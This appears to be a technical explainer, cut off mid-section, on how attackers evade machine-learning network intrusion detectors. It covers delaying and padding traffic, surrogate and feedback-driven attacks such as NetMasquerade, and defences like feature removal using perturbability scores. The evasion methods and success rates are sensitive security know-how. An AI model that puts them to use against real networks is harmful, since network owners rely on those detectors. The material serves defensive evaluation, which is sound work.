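# Partial Defences Against Evasion of Machine-Learning Network Intrusion Detectors

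## How learned intrusion detectors are evaded

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Many newer ones use a machine-learning classifier, which is trained on example traffic and then scores the traffic on the network. In an evasion attack, someone alters malicious traffic so that a classifier already in use labels it benign while the attack still works. Most published defences make evasion harder but not impossible, so anyone who installs one needs to know what an attacker can still do.

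### From packets to an alert

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned NIDS as a system that captures traffic, extracts features from it and passes them to a classifier. Capturing traffic means copying packets off the network link, and extracting features means turning those copies into numbers. Most commonly, the software groups the packets of one connection into a flow and summarises the flow as a row of features, such as its duration, packet count and byte count, and quantities computed from these.

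A machine guessing passwords on a server might send a flow of 40 packets carrying 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds. The extractor calculates 20 packets per second, 3,000 bytes per second, a mean packet size of 150 bytes and a mean gap between packets of 0.051 seconds. These features have very different ranges, so the next step scales them. A common method subtracts each feature's smallest value in the training data and divides by its range. If the training flows ranged from 0 to 100 packets per second and from 0 to 10,000 bytes per second, the example flow has a scaled packet rate p of 0.20 and a scaled byte rate b of 0.30.

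The classifier turns the scaled row into a score. A toy classifier that uses only the two rates, p and b, might compute z = 10p + 10b − 3.2 and then a score of 1/(1 + e^−z), which lies between 0 and 1. The example flow has z = 1.8 and a score of 0.86, which is above the alert threshold of 0.5, so the system raises an alert. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but produce more false alarms.

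Real classifiers use many more features, and no formula this short describes their behaviour. Kitsune, the detector that Han and colleagues tested most fully, uses a set of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce ordinary traffic from a compressed version of it. Its score is the reproduction error, so a high score marks traffic as anomalous.

Kitsune's extractor, AfterImage, produces a row of features for every packet, using running statistics of packet size, count and timing over several recent time windows, whereas a flow-level extractor such as CICFlowMeter summarises whole connections. Neither inspects packet contents. Doing so is computationally demanding and often impossible because so much traffic is encrypted. Detectors that rely on these features are therefore suited to detecting attacks that depend on volume or repetition (floods, scans, password guessing, botnets),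 but are of little use against a malicious database query inside a single request. Han and colleagues found flow-level features slightly harder to evade overall, but the choice of classifier could reverse that. Against a support vector machine, a standard classifier, their botnet traffic evaded detection 40% of the time with packet-level features and 85% with flow-level ones.

Signature detection looks for a recognisable trace of an attack that somebody has already analysed, typically a fixed string, rather than computing a score of this sort. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that signatures give few false alarms but miss new attacks and become outdated quickly, while a model of normal behaviour can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms. An attacker evades a signature by hiding the pattern it matches,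 whereas evading a learned detector requires changing the numbers that describe the traffic enough to cross the detector's decision boundary.

### Changing the traffic and changing the numbers

Suppose the password guesser waits a little longer before each packet, so that the same 40 packets take 4 seconds. This one change alters the duration, both rates and the mean gap together, and the score falls to 0.33, below the threshold. The attack still runs, but at half the speed. The table compares this change with one that edits the classifier's inputs directly.

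| | Original flow | Delayed traffic | Edited numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| Packets | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Packets per second | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Mean gap | 0.051 s | 0.103 s | 0.051 s |
| Mean packet size | 150 bytes | 150 bytes | 150 bytes |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The delay is an attack in traffic space, which some papers call problem space, because it alters real packets and the features change as a result. The last column shows an attack in feature space using the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique from image recognition. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the formula as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where x is the scaled row, J measures the classifier's error, and the sign of the gradient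 ∇J gives the direction to move each feature to increase that error. Every feature that affects the score moves by the same amount, ε. With ε = 0.1, both scaled rates drop by 0.1, and the toy classifier again gives a score below the threshold.

Attacks designed for images can produce impossible network flows when applied to flow features. Pixels can be changed independently, but flow features depend on one another. For example, an altered row might record a duration of 2 seconds, even though its 40 packets at 10 per second would take 4 seconds and its 6,000 bytes at 2,000 per second would take 3. For this reason, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reports doubts about applying generic image attacks to network data.

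Extraction prevents an attacker from starting with a row that scores well and working backwards to the packets. Many different sequences of packets give the same row. For example, the 40 packets could be spread evenly over the 4 seconds or bunched at either end without changing any figure in the table. Other rows, like the edited one, correspond to no traffic at all. The attacker also cannot follow a gradient back through the extractor, because packets come in whole numbers and the calculation is not differentiable. Malware researchers face the same obstacle with programs instead of packets, and *REPLICANT* (2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem.

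Han and colleagues avoided this problem by searching from traffic to features. Their method first looks for a benign-scoring row close to the malicious one, without checking whether any traffic could produce it. It then tries many combinations of delays and added packets, extracts the features of each, and keeps the version closest to that row. The search limits the number of added packets and the total duration, both relative to the original traffic. In most cases, allowing 50% more packets and five times the duration raised evasion by 20 to 30% over allowing 20% more packets and twice the duration. The delay in the toy example would fit within the smaller limits.

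*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) draws on a formal account by Pierazzi and colleagues, in which a realistic alteration must use transformations the attacker can perform, preserve what the attack does, survive preprocessing and remain plausible. Changing a real object also changes features the attacker did not intend to alter, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. On this account, success rates measured by editing features directly overstate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. Keeping the edited values within plausible bounds only partly solves this problem. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow within such bounds, but acknowledges that the resulting feature values may still be impossible to produce in real traffic.

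Feature-space tests can also underestimate evasion, because they usually allow only small steps and a modest change to traffic can be a large step in feature space. The delay in the table moved the scaled byte rate by 0.15, so a test limited to ε = 0.1 would never have tried it. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) makes this point about defences that protect a fixed distance around each feature row, since inserting a few packets can move a flow well outside that distance. Evasion rates in feature space, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of how safe a detector is.

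### What the attacker knows and can observe

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the traffic that reaches the classifier but not the classifier itself. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists the two separately, each with its own mitigations. The distinction matters because screening the training data does not protect against delays that an attacker later adds to the traffic.

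Researchers sort evasion attacks by the attacker's access to the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including the classifier's parameters, and can compute the gradient in the formula above. A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters or the training data, and may or may not be able to observe the detector's decisions. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, but papers define them differently. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) uses the term for partial knowledge in general. Han and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows which features the detector uses but nothing about its classifier. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), the gray-box attacker has data similar to the training data but no direct access to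 the classifier. Because the definitions differ, two gray-box results may not be comparable.

An attacker who can observe some feedback may probe the detector by sending traffic to learn how it responds. Alatwi and Morisset describe a loop in which the attacker alters a few features, sends the traffic, looks for a sign of success or failure, such as an acknowledgement or silence, and adjusts.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on whatever traffic is available and craft traffic that evades it. The attack transfers if the same traffic also evades the real detector. This can happen because classifiers trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

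The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of altered malicious samples that the detector classifies as benign. If the detector labels 340 of 1,000 altered malicious flows as benign, the ASR is 34%. Some papers count differently. Han and colleagues, for example, calculate the rate only over traffic that the detector caught before alteration.

Han and colleagues' results against Kitsune show how well an attack can work through transfer alone, without querying the detector. An attacker who knew the detector's features and had the larger budget got 99% of the botnet traffic past it, 98% of a port scan and 56% of a distributed flood. With a guessed feature set, the figures were 83%, 36% and 33%. Not knowing the features reduced the botnet's success only a little but removed most of the port scan's, a difference that a single average over attack types would have hidden. The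 flood was harder to disguise in both cases because its original features were too far from those of benign traffic for the budget to close the gap. They also replayed the altered traffic in a test network and confirmed that the attacks still worked, though the floods lost some bandwidth.

Passing a white-box test does not prove that a detector will resist attackers with less access. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* tests only white-box attacks, on the ground that a model able to withstand them must resist weaker ones. That holds for the best possible white-box attack, but nobody can be sure of having run it. Han and colleagues compared their own method with an earlier white-box method against an isolation forest, a classifier built from random decision trees. The white-box method got under 1% of the botnet traffic past the classifier, while theirs, with less access, got 34% past it.

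### An older contest, and the first partial remedy

Evasion is older than learned detection. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied signature systems that searched the contents of connections for strings that indicate an attack. Such a system copies packets as they pass and must predict how the receiving machine will handle them. The prediction can be wrong because machines differ in which malformed packets they accept, and a machine short of memory may drop packets it would normally accept.

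Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit the gap. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects, so the monitor's copy of the conversation contains extra material and the string no longer matches. In evasion, a term they used more narrowly than later writers do, packets get past the monitor to the receiving machine because the two handle them inconsistently. They tried their attacks on four of the most popular commercial systems, and all were vulnerable to every class of attack.

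Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed the traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites or discards ambiguous incoming packets before they reach the monitor. They went through the packet headers field by field and identified 73 normalisations, of which their software performed 54. The software handled about 100,000 packets per second on an ordinary computer of the day, which they estimated was enough for a 100-megabit link in both directions.

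Some normalisations broke diagnostic tools such as traceroute or slowed connections over long distances, so each site had to decide which ones it could tolerate. After a restart, the normaliser had no record of the settings agreed for connections already in progress. It also could not remove one ambiguity. A marker in the header can make a receiving program read the text "robot" as "root", and whether it does depends only on that program's own settings. Handley and colleagues thought this case harmless in practice, but concluded more generally that normalisation reduces the opportunities for evasion without eliminating them.

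Normalisation only partly addresses evasion of learned detectors. Han and colleagues' attack adds some packets that the receiving machine ignores. Older insertion attacks used such packets to break up a string that a signature would match, whereas this attack uses them to shift the flow's statistics. A normaliser might well discard some of these packets, but it does not address delays, because delayed packets are valid and the monitor and the receiving machine agree on what they contain. Han and colleagues also found that attacks designed for signature systems had almost no effect on learned detectors, since they mostly rearranged contents that learned detectors never read.

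The normaliser is an early example of a partial defence, a measure that lowers the evasion rate but leaves it above zero. The residual evasion is the rate that remains for a stated attacker and budget. Alatwi and Morisset summarise an experiment in which Apruzzese and colleagues altered three features of botnet traffic flows (duration, bytes and packets). A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had a recall (the share of malicious flows it caught) of 0.97 on unaltered traffic and 0.34 under attack. Retraining on altered samples with the correct labels raised recall under attack to 0.60, and removing the three features before training raised it to 0.89.

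A partial defence should be judged by how often evasion still succeeds, which features it still works through, and which attackers the defence was tested against. Retraining reduced the share of malicious flows that the random forest missed from 66% to 40%, a large improvement, but the absence of an alert is still hard to trust at that rate. Once the three features are removed, changing them achieves nothing, so the 11% still missed may have little to do with evasion and may simply result from the detector having less information. The experiment did not test attacks through the remaining features. Its alterations were random increases, and an attacker who knew about the retraining could choose them more carefully.

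## Specifying the attacker

A residual evasion rate applies only to the attacker it was measured against. A defence that stops an attacker who adds random delays may fail against one who can first try hundreds of variants and see which get through. Before looking at results, anyone comparing defences should therefore write down which attacker the defence has to stop.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, provide a starting point. They describe an attacker by five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback on the detector's decisions, and the ability to alter real traffic or only feature values. A full specification also needs the attacker's goal and limits, since delays and extra packets cost the attacker something and can ruin the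 attack. For the password guesser described earlier, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get password-guessing flows labelled benign |
| Position | Outside the network, controlling one end of each connection |
| Features | Knows that the detector uses flow statistics, but not which ones |
| Model and training data | No access |
| Feedback | Can see whether the server replies |
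| Probes | At most 500 in a week |
| Foresight | Knows the whole packet sequence in advance, because a script sends it |
| Delay | The attack may take up to twice as long |
| Extra traffic | At most 20% more packets |
| Function | Every guess still reaches the server |

A test's assumptions about the attacker affect its result even when they are unstated. Any altered traffic contains some amount of delay, for example, and any simulated attacker either sees the detector's decisions or does not. The attacker's position is easy to overlook. Apruzzese and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls a machine inside the monitored network, whereas other researchers assume an outsider, and the two attackers can observe different things.

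### The attacker's objective

Han and colleagues express the attack as an optimisation problem:

minimise C′(E′(t̂)) + λ · L*(t̂, t), over all t̂ in M_s(t)

Here t is the original malicious traffic and t̂ is an altered version of it. E′ is the attacker's feature extractor, which matches the detector's if the attacker knows the features and is a guess otherwise. C′ is the surrogate classifier, so C′(E′(t̂)) is the malicious score that the attacker expects the altered traffic to receive. L* measures how much delay and traffic the alteration adds, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to L*. M_s(t) is the set of alterations that keep the attack working.

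This formula does not include the real detector. An attacker with a poor surrogate could solve the problem perfectly and still trigger an alert, so evasion depends on whether the solution transfers from the surrogate to the real one.

The toy classifier from the previous section can serve as the surrogate to show what λ does. Suppose that the password guesser can only slow down, and that the cost is the extra time divided by the original 2 seconds.

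| Duration | Surrogate score | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (unaltered) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 s | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 6 s | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 8 s | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Of these options, the patient attacker (λ = 0.1) does best with the 6-second version and the impatient one (λ = 0.2) with the 4-second version. At λ = 0.6, even the 4-second version would total 0.93, so the attacker would do better to leave the traffic unchanged.

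Han and colleagues could not solve the problem in this form, partly because L* is hard to define for real traffic, so they searched instead for a nearby row that scores as benign. The search assumes that a short move in feature space requires little delay and few added packets. They checked this on botnet traffic and found a correlation of 0.87 between the distance moved and a combined measure of delay and added packets, although they counted only the cases where the search got more than 70% of the way to its target. They replaced λ with caps on delay and added packets. Caps also suit a defender, who can find out how long a server waits before closing a connection but cannot observe an attacker's patience.

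M_s(t) needs a definition for each type of attack. Han and colleagues never delete or reorder the original packets, and they judge the altered attack by its end result, the number of malicious actions and the time taken. Their altered password-guessing attack still made all 60 attempts but took 11.3 seconds instead of 2.8, which may not matter to the attacker. Their altered distributed flood (DDoS) fell from 107 to 68 megabits per second, losing over a third of its bandwidth. A specification requiring a flood to keep 80% of its bandwidth would count that as a failed attack, even if it evaded the detector.

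### What knowledge of the features is worth

Han and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew some of Kitsune's features, in addition to those who knew all or none of them. The table gives the percentage of originally detected malicious traffic that then evaded detection, for all six types of attack.

| Features known | Botnet | Fuzzing | SSDP flood | Port scan | Password guessing | DDoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
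| None | 83.46 | 82.68 | 53.19 | 35.56 | 49.50 | 33.06 |
| 50% | 98.77 | 98.64 | 68.79 | 72.72 | 52.43 | 41.22 |
| 75% | 99.28 | 98.26 | 82.62 | 76.82 | 60.12 | 50.45 |
| All | 99.42 | 98.69 | 78.53 | 97.66 | 71.81 | 55.94 |

Fuzzing sends malformed input to find flaws, and an SSDP flood abuses a device-discovery protocol. For the botnet and the fuzzing, knowing half the features was almost as good as knowing all of them, but the port scan gained another 25 points when the attacker also knew the other half. The SSDP flood did slightly worse with full knowledge than with 75%, so differences of a few points probably reflect the search's random starting positions more than the attacker's knowledge.

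The attacker in the top row lacked Kitsune's own features but still had some useful knowledge. It used other features that detectors commonly compute, and such features overlap in what they measure. Keeping the feature list secret would help more if the detector measured something unusual, but this experiment did not test that. The attacker also needed benign traffic to train the surrogate. In the threat model, this traffic comes from a network the attacker controls, but in the experiments it seems to come from the same datasets as the detector's traffic, which makes transfer easier.

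DDoS was the hardest attack to disguise because it started so far from benign traffic. Kitsune's score for the original flood was many orders of magnitude higher than for the other attacks. Han and colleagues found that altering the DDoS traffic reduced its score by over 99.99%, the largest reduction among the six attacks, yet at most 56% of the traffic evaded detection. If the alert threshold were 1 and the flood scored 100,000, a 99.99% reduction would leave a score of 10, which would still trigger an alert.

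Some attackers need no surrogate. Random changes to packet timing, under the same time limit, got 63% of the botnet traffic past Kitsune but only 14% of the DDoS traffic. For the botnet, an attacker could therefore get most of the available success without knowing anything about the detector. Defences should be tested against random changes as well as sophisticated attacks, because random changes are the easiest to carry out.

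### Learning from pass or fail

An attacker who gets feedback from the detector can correct a bad guess. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* describes NetMasquerade, an attack that learns only from whether the detector lets traffic through. The attacker is outside the network and knows nothing about the features, the model or its training data. The detector sits in line with the traffic and drops what it classifies as malicious, so the attacker can tell whether traffic passed by whether the machine behind the detector replies.

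NetMasquerade has two stages. First, a network similar to a language model learns the usual packet sizes and gaps between packets from over a million flows recorded on a public internet backbone. A second, smaller network then learns by trial and error where to change a delay or insert a packet in a malicious flow, and the first network fills in a realistic value. The second network's reward has much the same parts as Han and colleagues' objective. It rises when more of the original packets get through, falls by a fixed amount with each change and, for floods, includes the sending rate. The attack makes at most ten changes to a flow.

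The test covered six detectors and twelve types of attack. The table gives the average ASR over the twelve types. It also includes results for random delays and for Han and colleagues' attack, which received no feedback.

| Detector | Random delays | Han and colleagues' attack | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 11% | 58% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 18% | 40% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 19% | 48% | 98% |
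| Recurrent network | 13% | 27% | 98% |
| CICFlowMeter with a neural network | 22% | 34% | 96% |
| Kitsune | 12% | (features known) | 92% |

In the first five rows, Han and colleagues' attack used Kitsune's extractor as a substitute for the unknown features. It was much less successful there than NetMasquerade, which suggests that feedback helps a great deal when an attacker does not know the features. However, NetMasquerade's designers made this comparison and retrained the older attack themselves.

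NetMasquerade's stated average attack success rate (ASR) is 96.65%. The paper's text gives its ASR against Kitsune as 0.991, but the results table gives 0.9177. The table's figure is almost certainly right, because it is the mean of the twelve Kitsune entries and produces the stated overall average, whereas 0.991 would produce an average of 97.9%. The lowest individual results were about 75%, for encrypted spam against Kitsune and the CICFlowMeter detector. These rates count every malicious flow that the detector missed, so they are not directly comparable with the figures from Han and colleagues' own experiments.

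Against NetBeacon, the attack reached on average 35.6% of its final ASR after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. If the final ASR was close to the 98% in the table, these shares correspond to ASRs of roughly 35%, 69% and 87%. Learning usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, though spam against the recurrent network may have needed more. A test that allows 200 probes therefore represents a much weaker attacker than one that allows 1,000.

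The feedback does not have to be perfect. When 5% of the pass or fail signals were wrong, the attack success rate fell by 6.3 percentage points on average, and at 30% it fell further but did not collapse. Once trained, the attack can also run without feedback, because it has learned to estimate when a flow has changed enough. Monitoring for probes can therefore catch the preparation but may miss the attack itself.

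Whisper, which analyses the rhythm of a flow's packets, had resisted earlier evasion attacks in its designers' tests, but NetMasquerade evaded it 99% of the time. The researchers also added BARS, a defence that guarantees a stable decision within a certain distance of each feature row, to Whisper and the recurrent network. The ASR stayed high across eight datasets and rose on some, probably because the random noise that BARS adds made the detector less accurate. The researchers attribute the high ASR to the inserted packets, which move a flow outside the guaranteed distance. They expect ordinary adversarial training in feature space to fail for the same reason, but they did not test this or the remedies they suggest, such as training on altered traffic or varying the model at random.

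All of these tests replayed public datasets against detectors that the researchers trained themselves, with no live network and no security staff. For the four botnets, the detectors' benign training traffic was recorded at the same backbone point as the attacker's, but two months later. The researchers consider the two samples uncorrelated, but a real outsider might have a less similar sample.

### Altering traffic without seeing what comes next

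Han and colleagues' search and NetMasquerade both work on a complete malicious flow. That suits a scan or a password-guessing script, whose packets the attacker can plan in advance, but not an attacker typing commands into a compromised machine, who does not know what the next packets will be.

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measures the difference this makes, though against censorship classifiers rather than intrusion detectors. The evader pads and delays the first 30 packets of a blocked application's connection so that the classifier mistakes it for a particular permitted application, which is a stricter goal than looking benign in general. The evader trains on surrogates, never queries the real classifier and may add at most 30% in bytes and 50% in time.

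When the evader could see all 30 packets in advance, the disguise worked on average 82.0% of the time on a dataset of VPN traffic and 81.8% of the time on a dataset of mobile app traffic. When the evader had to commit to each packet before seeing the next, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. An evaluation that lets the attacker see the whole flow could therefore greatly overstate the risk from interactive attacks, although the size of the drop may differ for intrusion detectors.

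Wu and colleagues also give their evader a cooperating relay on the far side of the classifier, so it can shape traffic in both directions. A botnet operator who controls both the infected machine and the server it contacts can do the same, but an outsider scanning a network can't shape the replies, because they come from the victim. With full visibility, the disguise still worked 48% of the time when the evader had no traffic from the target network, and 43.5% of the time after four rounds in which both the evader and the censor retrained. Neither experiment tested an evader without foresight.

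### Whether real attackers have this access

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most published attacks assume too much. Their survey lists 39 attack scenarios published up to March 2021. Of these, 18 give the attacker full knowledge of the trained model, and another 7 allow unlimited queries. Only 5 of the 39 alter real traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that defenders will spend money on unrealistic threats, or conclude that learned detectors are useless.

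They mainly doubt that the attacker would get feedback. A detector normally sends its alerts to an administrator's console, so the attacker learns nothing until a person reacts. They identify three exceptions: the detector automatically blocks traffic, the attacker gains access to the console or logs, or the attacker buys the same commercial product and experiments on it privately. Console access is unlikely, and a purchased copy may be configured differently from the target. Private testing can still work well. Researchers who examined the phishing classifier in Google's Chrome browser could query their own copy without limit and reduced a malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

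Even with automatic blocking, the attacker has to know that blocking caused the lack of a response, and every probe risks detection by another security tool. Sending probes slowly reduces that risk but can make the work take days or weeks.

NetMasquerade replies that many detectors do block traffic in line and that its attack needs few probes. It notes that a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second, and that the attack's probe count is below the level at which common products report a scan. This comparison leaves out the detector under attack, which can log every probe it blocks. Many probes will fail early in the attack's training, so the attack could leave hundreds of entries in that log.

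Whether analysts would notice an attacker's blocked probes depends on how many false alarms they see. A network with a million flows a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms daily. An attacker whose probes were blocked 500 times over a week would add about 70 alerts a day, which analysts could easily miss. If the same network had 20 false alarms a day, the probes would stand out.

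Apruzzese and colleagues accept some probing. They consider a few dozen queries unlikely to prompt an investigation, and cite a 2019 attack that used about that many to evade botnet detectors almost 80% of the time. NetMasquerade's learning curve starts at 200 probes, so its strongest results need far more probes than Apruzzese and colleagues would accept.

There is less disagreement about attacks without feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues think the most realistic attacker alters real traffic and knows some of the features, but has no access to the model, its training data or its decisions. They consider complete ignorance as implausible as complete knowledge, because an expert could usually guess part of the feature set. As an example of a realistic attack, they cite one by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that cut detection from 99.9% to 70% under these conditions.

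Han and colleagues' attack also fits this description. The survey, which cites a 2020 preprint, lists it as needing hundreds of queries, but the published version uses neither the detector's labels nor its scores. When the attacker knew half the features, the method got between 41% and 99% of the malicious traffic past Kitsune, depending on the attack being disguised. Defenders therefore have good reason to test against transfer attacks, even if they doubt that attackers can get feedback from the detector. However, the surrogate's benign traffic may have resembled the target network's more closely than a real attacker's would, which would weaken this evidence.

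### Settling the question for one network

A defender can measure most of the disputed items. To find out whether outsiders get feedback, authorised testers can send both traffic that the detector flags and traffic that it does not from outside the network, and compare what the sender sees. If the detector only raises alerts, the sender should see no difference, and the specification can set the number of live probes to zero. If it blocks traffic, the same test measures how reliable the signal is, since closed services and lost packets can also leave the sender without a reply. A 5% error rate in this signal would barely have hindered NetMasquerade.

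The testers can set the number of probes by repeating the exercise at different speeds and from different numbers of addresses, and recording when the defenders respond. A thousand probes spread over four weeks is about 36 a day. If staff block an address after 50 suspicious flows, an attacker needs 20 addresses to send 1,000 probes. That is easy for someone with a botnet but may deter other attackers. The count should include the detector's own alerts and continue until a person or a rule responds, because an unread alert does not stop the probing.

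How much the attacker knows about the detector's features depends mainly on the product. A defender using a published extractor such as CICFlowMeter should assume that the attacker knows every feature, and one using a commercial detector should assume that a well-funded attacker can buy a copy. If the feature set is private, the defender can train one surrogate that uses half of the features and another that uses none of them, both with benign traffic from a different network, and then measure how well traffic altered to evade the surrogates also evades the detector. This would also test the weak point in Han and colleagues' evidence.

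The limits on delay and extra traffic come from the protected services. Connection timeouts cap the gap between packets, account lockouts restrict how many passwords an attacker can try, and a flood does no harm below a certain bandwidth. If these figures are uncertain, the defender can test at two budgets, as Han and colleagues did, and report both results.

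## Finding and removing the features an attacker can change

Delays and extra packets help an attacker only if they change the numbers that the classifier uses. In the toy example, a classifier that used neither of the two rates, nor any other feature calculated from timing, would have given the delayed traffic the same score as the original. Several defences therefore find the features that an attacker can change and withhold them from the classifier. These defences work only if the defender correctly judges what the attacker controls and the remaining features can still separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

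### Direct, dependent and fixed features

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sort 13 common flow features by what an outside attacker can do to them. The source is the machine that opens the connection, which here belongs to the attacker, and the destination is the machine that answers.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Directly changeable | Duration, source packets, source bytes |
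| Dependent | Total packets, total bytes, total packets per second, source packets per second, destination packets per second |
| Treated as fixed | Destination packets, destination bytes, protocol, source port, destination port |

An attacker can change a flow's duration by adding delays, its source packet count by injecting packets, and its source byte count by adding padding. Any features calculated from these values also change. Suppose the password guesser's 40-packet flow lasts 2 seconds and contains 24 packets from the guesser and 16 replies from the server. The destination packet rate is then 8 per second. If the guesser stretches the flow to 4 seconds, the rate falls to 4 per second, even though the server sends the same replies. A defender who removed duration but kept this rate would leave the attacker much of the same control.

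Debicha and colleagues' attack, which is based on this grouping, changes only the three features in the first row. It moves their values in a malicious flow towards the benign averages in growing steps, pulling back any value that leaves its permitted range. At each step size it tries all seven combinations of the three features, starting with single features, and it stops as soon as a surrogate labels the flow benign. The search therefore favours small changes to few features, and the attacker never needs direct control of the other ten.

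### Scoring each feature

Commonly used datasets have far more than 13 features, and many of them do not fit neatly into one group. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, give each feature a score from 0 to 1. A feature that scores close to 1 is one that an attacker could change in real traffic without breaking either the connection or the attack. The score is the geometric mean of five fields:

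PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

| Field | Property of the feature | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PS₁ | Role in the connection | 0 if it identifies the protocol, is a critical address or identifier (such as an IP address or port number), or defines how the connection functions (such as its service or state); otherwise 1 |
| PS₂ | Number of possible values, PV | 1 if PV > 255; 0 if PV < 2; otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × (PV − 2)/(255 − 2) |
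| PS₃ | Number of correlated features, CF | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2^CF |
| PS₄ | Attacker's access | 0 if it describes replies or other connections and has no correlation with the attacker's own direction of the flow; 0.5 if it describes them but correlates with several features of that direction; 1 if it correlates highly with one such feature, or does not describe replies or other connections at all |
| PS₅ | Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 if changing it means altering the entire flow, as with a mean or standard deviation; otherwise 1 |

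The upper limit in PS₂ comes from image recognition, where a pixel's colour value runs from 0 to 255. A feature with only two values gives the attacker fewer options, so it scores 0.5.

PS₃ deals with correlated features. An attacker following the classifier's gradient might want a longer duration and shorter gaps between packets, which no flow can have. elShehaby and Matrawy put the chance that two correlated features need to move in compatible directions at one half, and each further correlated feature halves it again. They keep PS₃ above 0.5 because some attackers make changes without using a gradient, and a very well-informed attacker might work around the correlations.

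The next table applies the formula to five features. The field values are illustrative and assume that duration and byte rate each have three correlated features and that the others have none.

| Feature | PS₁ | PS₂ | PS₃ | PS₄ | PS₅ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | High |
| Two-valued flag set by the sender | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | High |
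| Bytes per second | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Medium |
| Smallest packet among the replies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Low |
| Destination port | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Low |

A score of 0.87 or more counts as high, exactly 0 as low, and anything between as medium. The 0.87 cutoff comes from the score with one field at 0.5 and the other four at 1, which is 0.5^(1/5) = 0.8706. Two fields at 0.5 would give 0.76. Since PS₃ always stays slightly above 0.5, correlation with other features, however many, never takes a feature out of the high class by itself. That seems right, because in the toy example a delay changed four correlated features at once and the traffic still evaded detection.

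The medium rating for bytes per second, which elShehaby and Matrawy also give it in their own classification, is harder to accept. The feature is rated medium rather than high because changing it means altering the whole flow, but a password guesser can do that by waiting a little before every packet, which only makes the attack slower.

The defence depends mostly on the low class, which a feature enters only if at least one of its fields is zero. PS₃ and PS₅ are never zero, and PS₂ is zero only for a feature that never varies, which is useless to a classifier. In practice, a low score therefore depends on judging either that changing the feature would break something (PS₁) or that the attacker cannot reach it (PS₄). The other fields only distinguish medium scores from high ones.

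elShehaby and Matrawy scored two widely used public datasets. In UNSW-NB15, 18 of the 47 features (38.3%) rated high, 4 medium and 25 low. In an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of 88 (35.2%) rated high, 19 medium and 38 low. They then went through eight papers on traffic-space attacks and worked out which features each attack would move. Most of these features had high ratings and a smaller number had medium ones. The features that came up most often were the gaps between packets, packet lengths and payload sizes in the attacker's direction. This check relies on their reading of the papers and on their knowledge of networks, as they did not measure which features moved.

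The same exercise lists destination packets and destination bytes among the features that several attacks could change, whereas Debicha and colleagues treat both as fixed. The difference may depend on how the server behaves, since it sends more traffic only if it acknowledges or answers an extra packet.

### Removing features or masking them

A defender can use the score in three ways. The first is removal, which deletes the high-rated features, and optionally the medium-rated ones, and trains the classifier on the rest. The second is masking during both training and use, which keeps the classifier's structure but replaces each unwanted value with a neutral constant, usually the feature's mean or median in the training data. The third is masking only at inference, when the finished detector scores live traffic. This needs no retraining, so a defender could add it to a running detector immediately.

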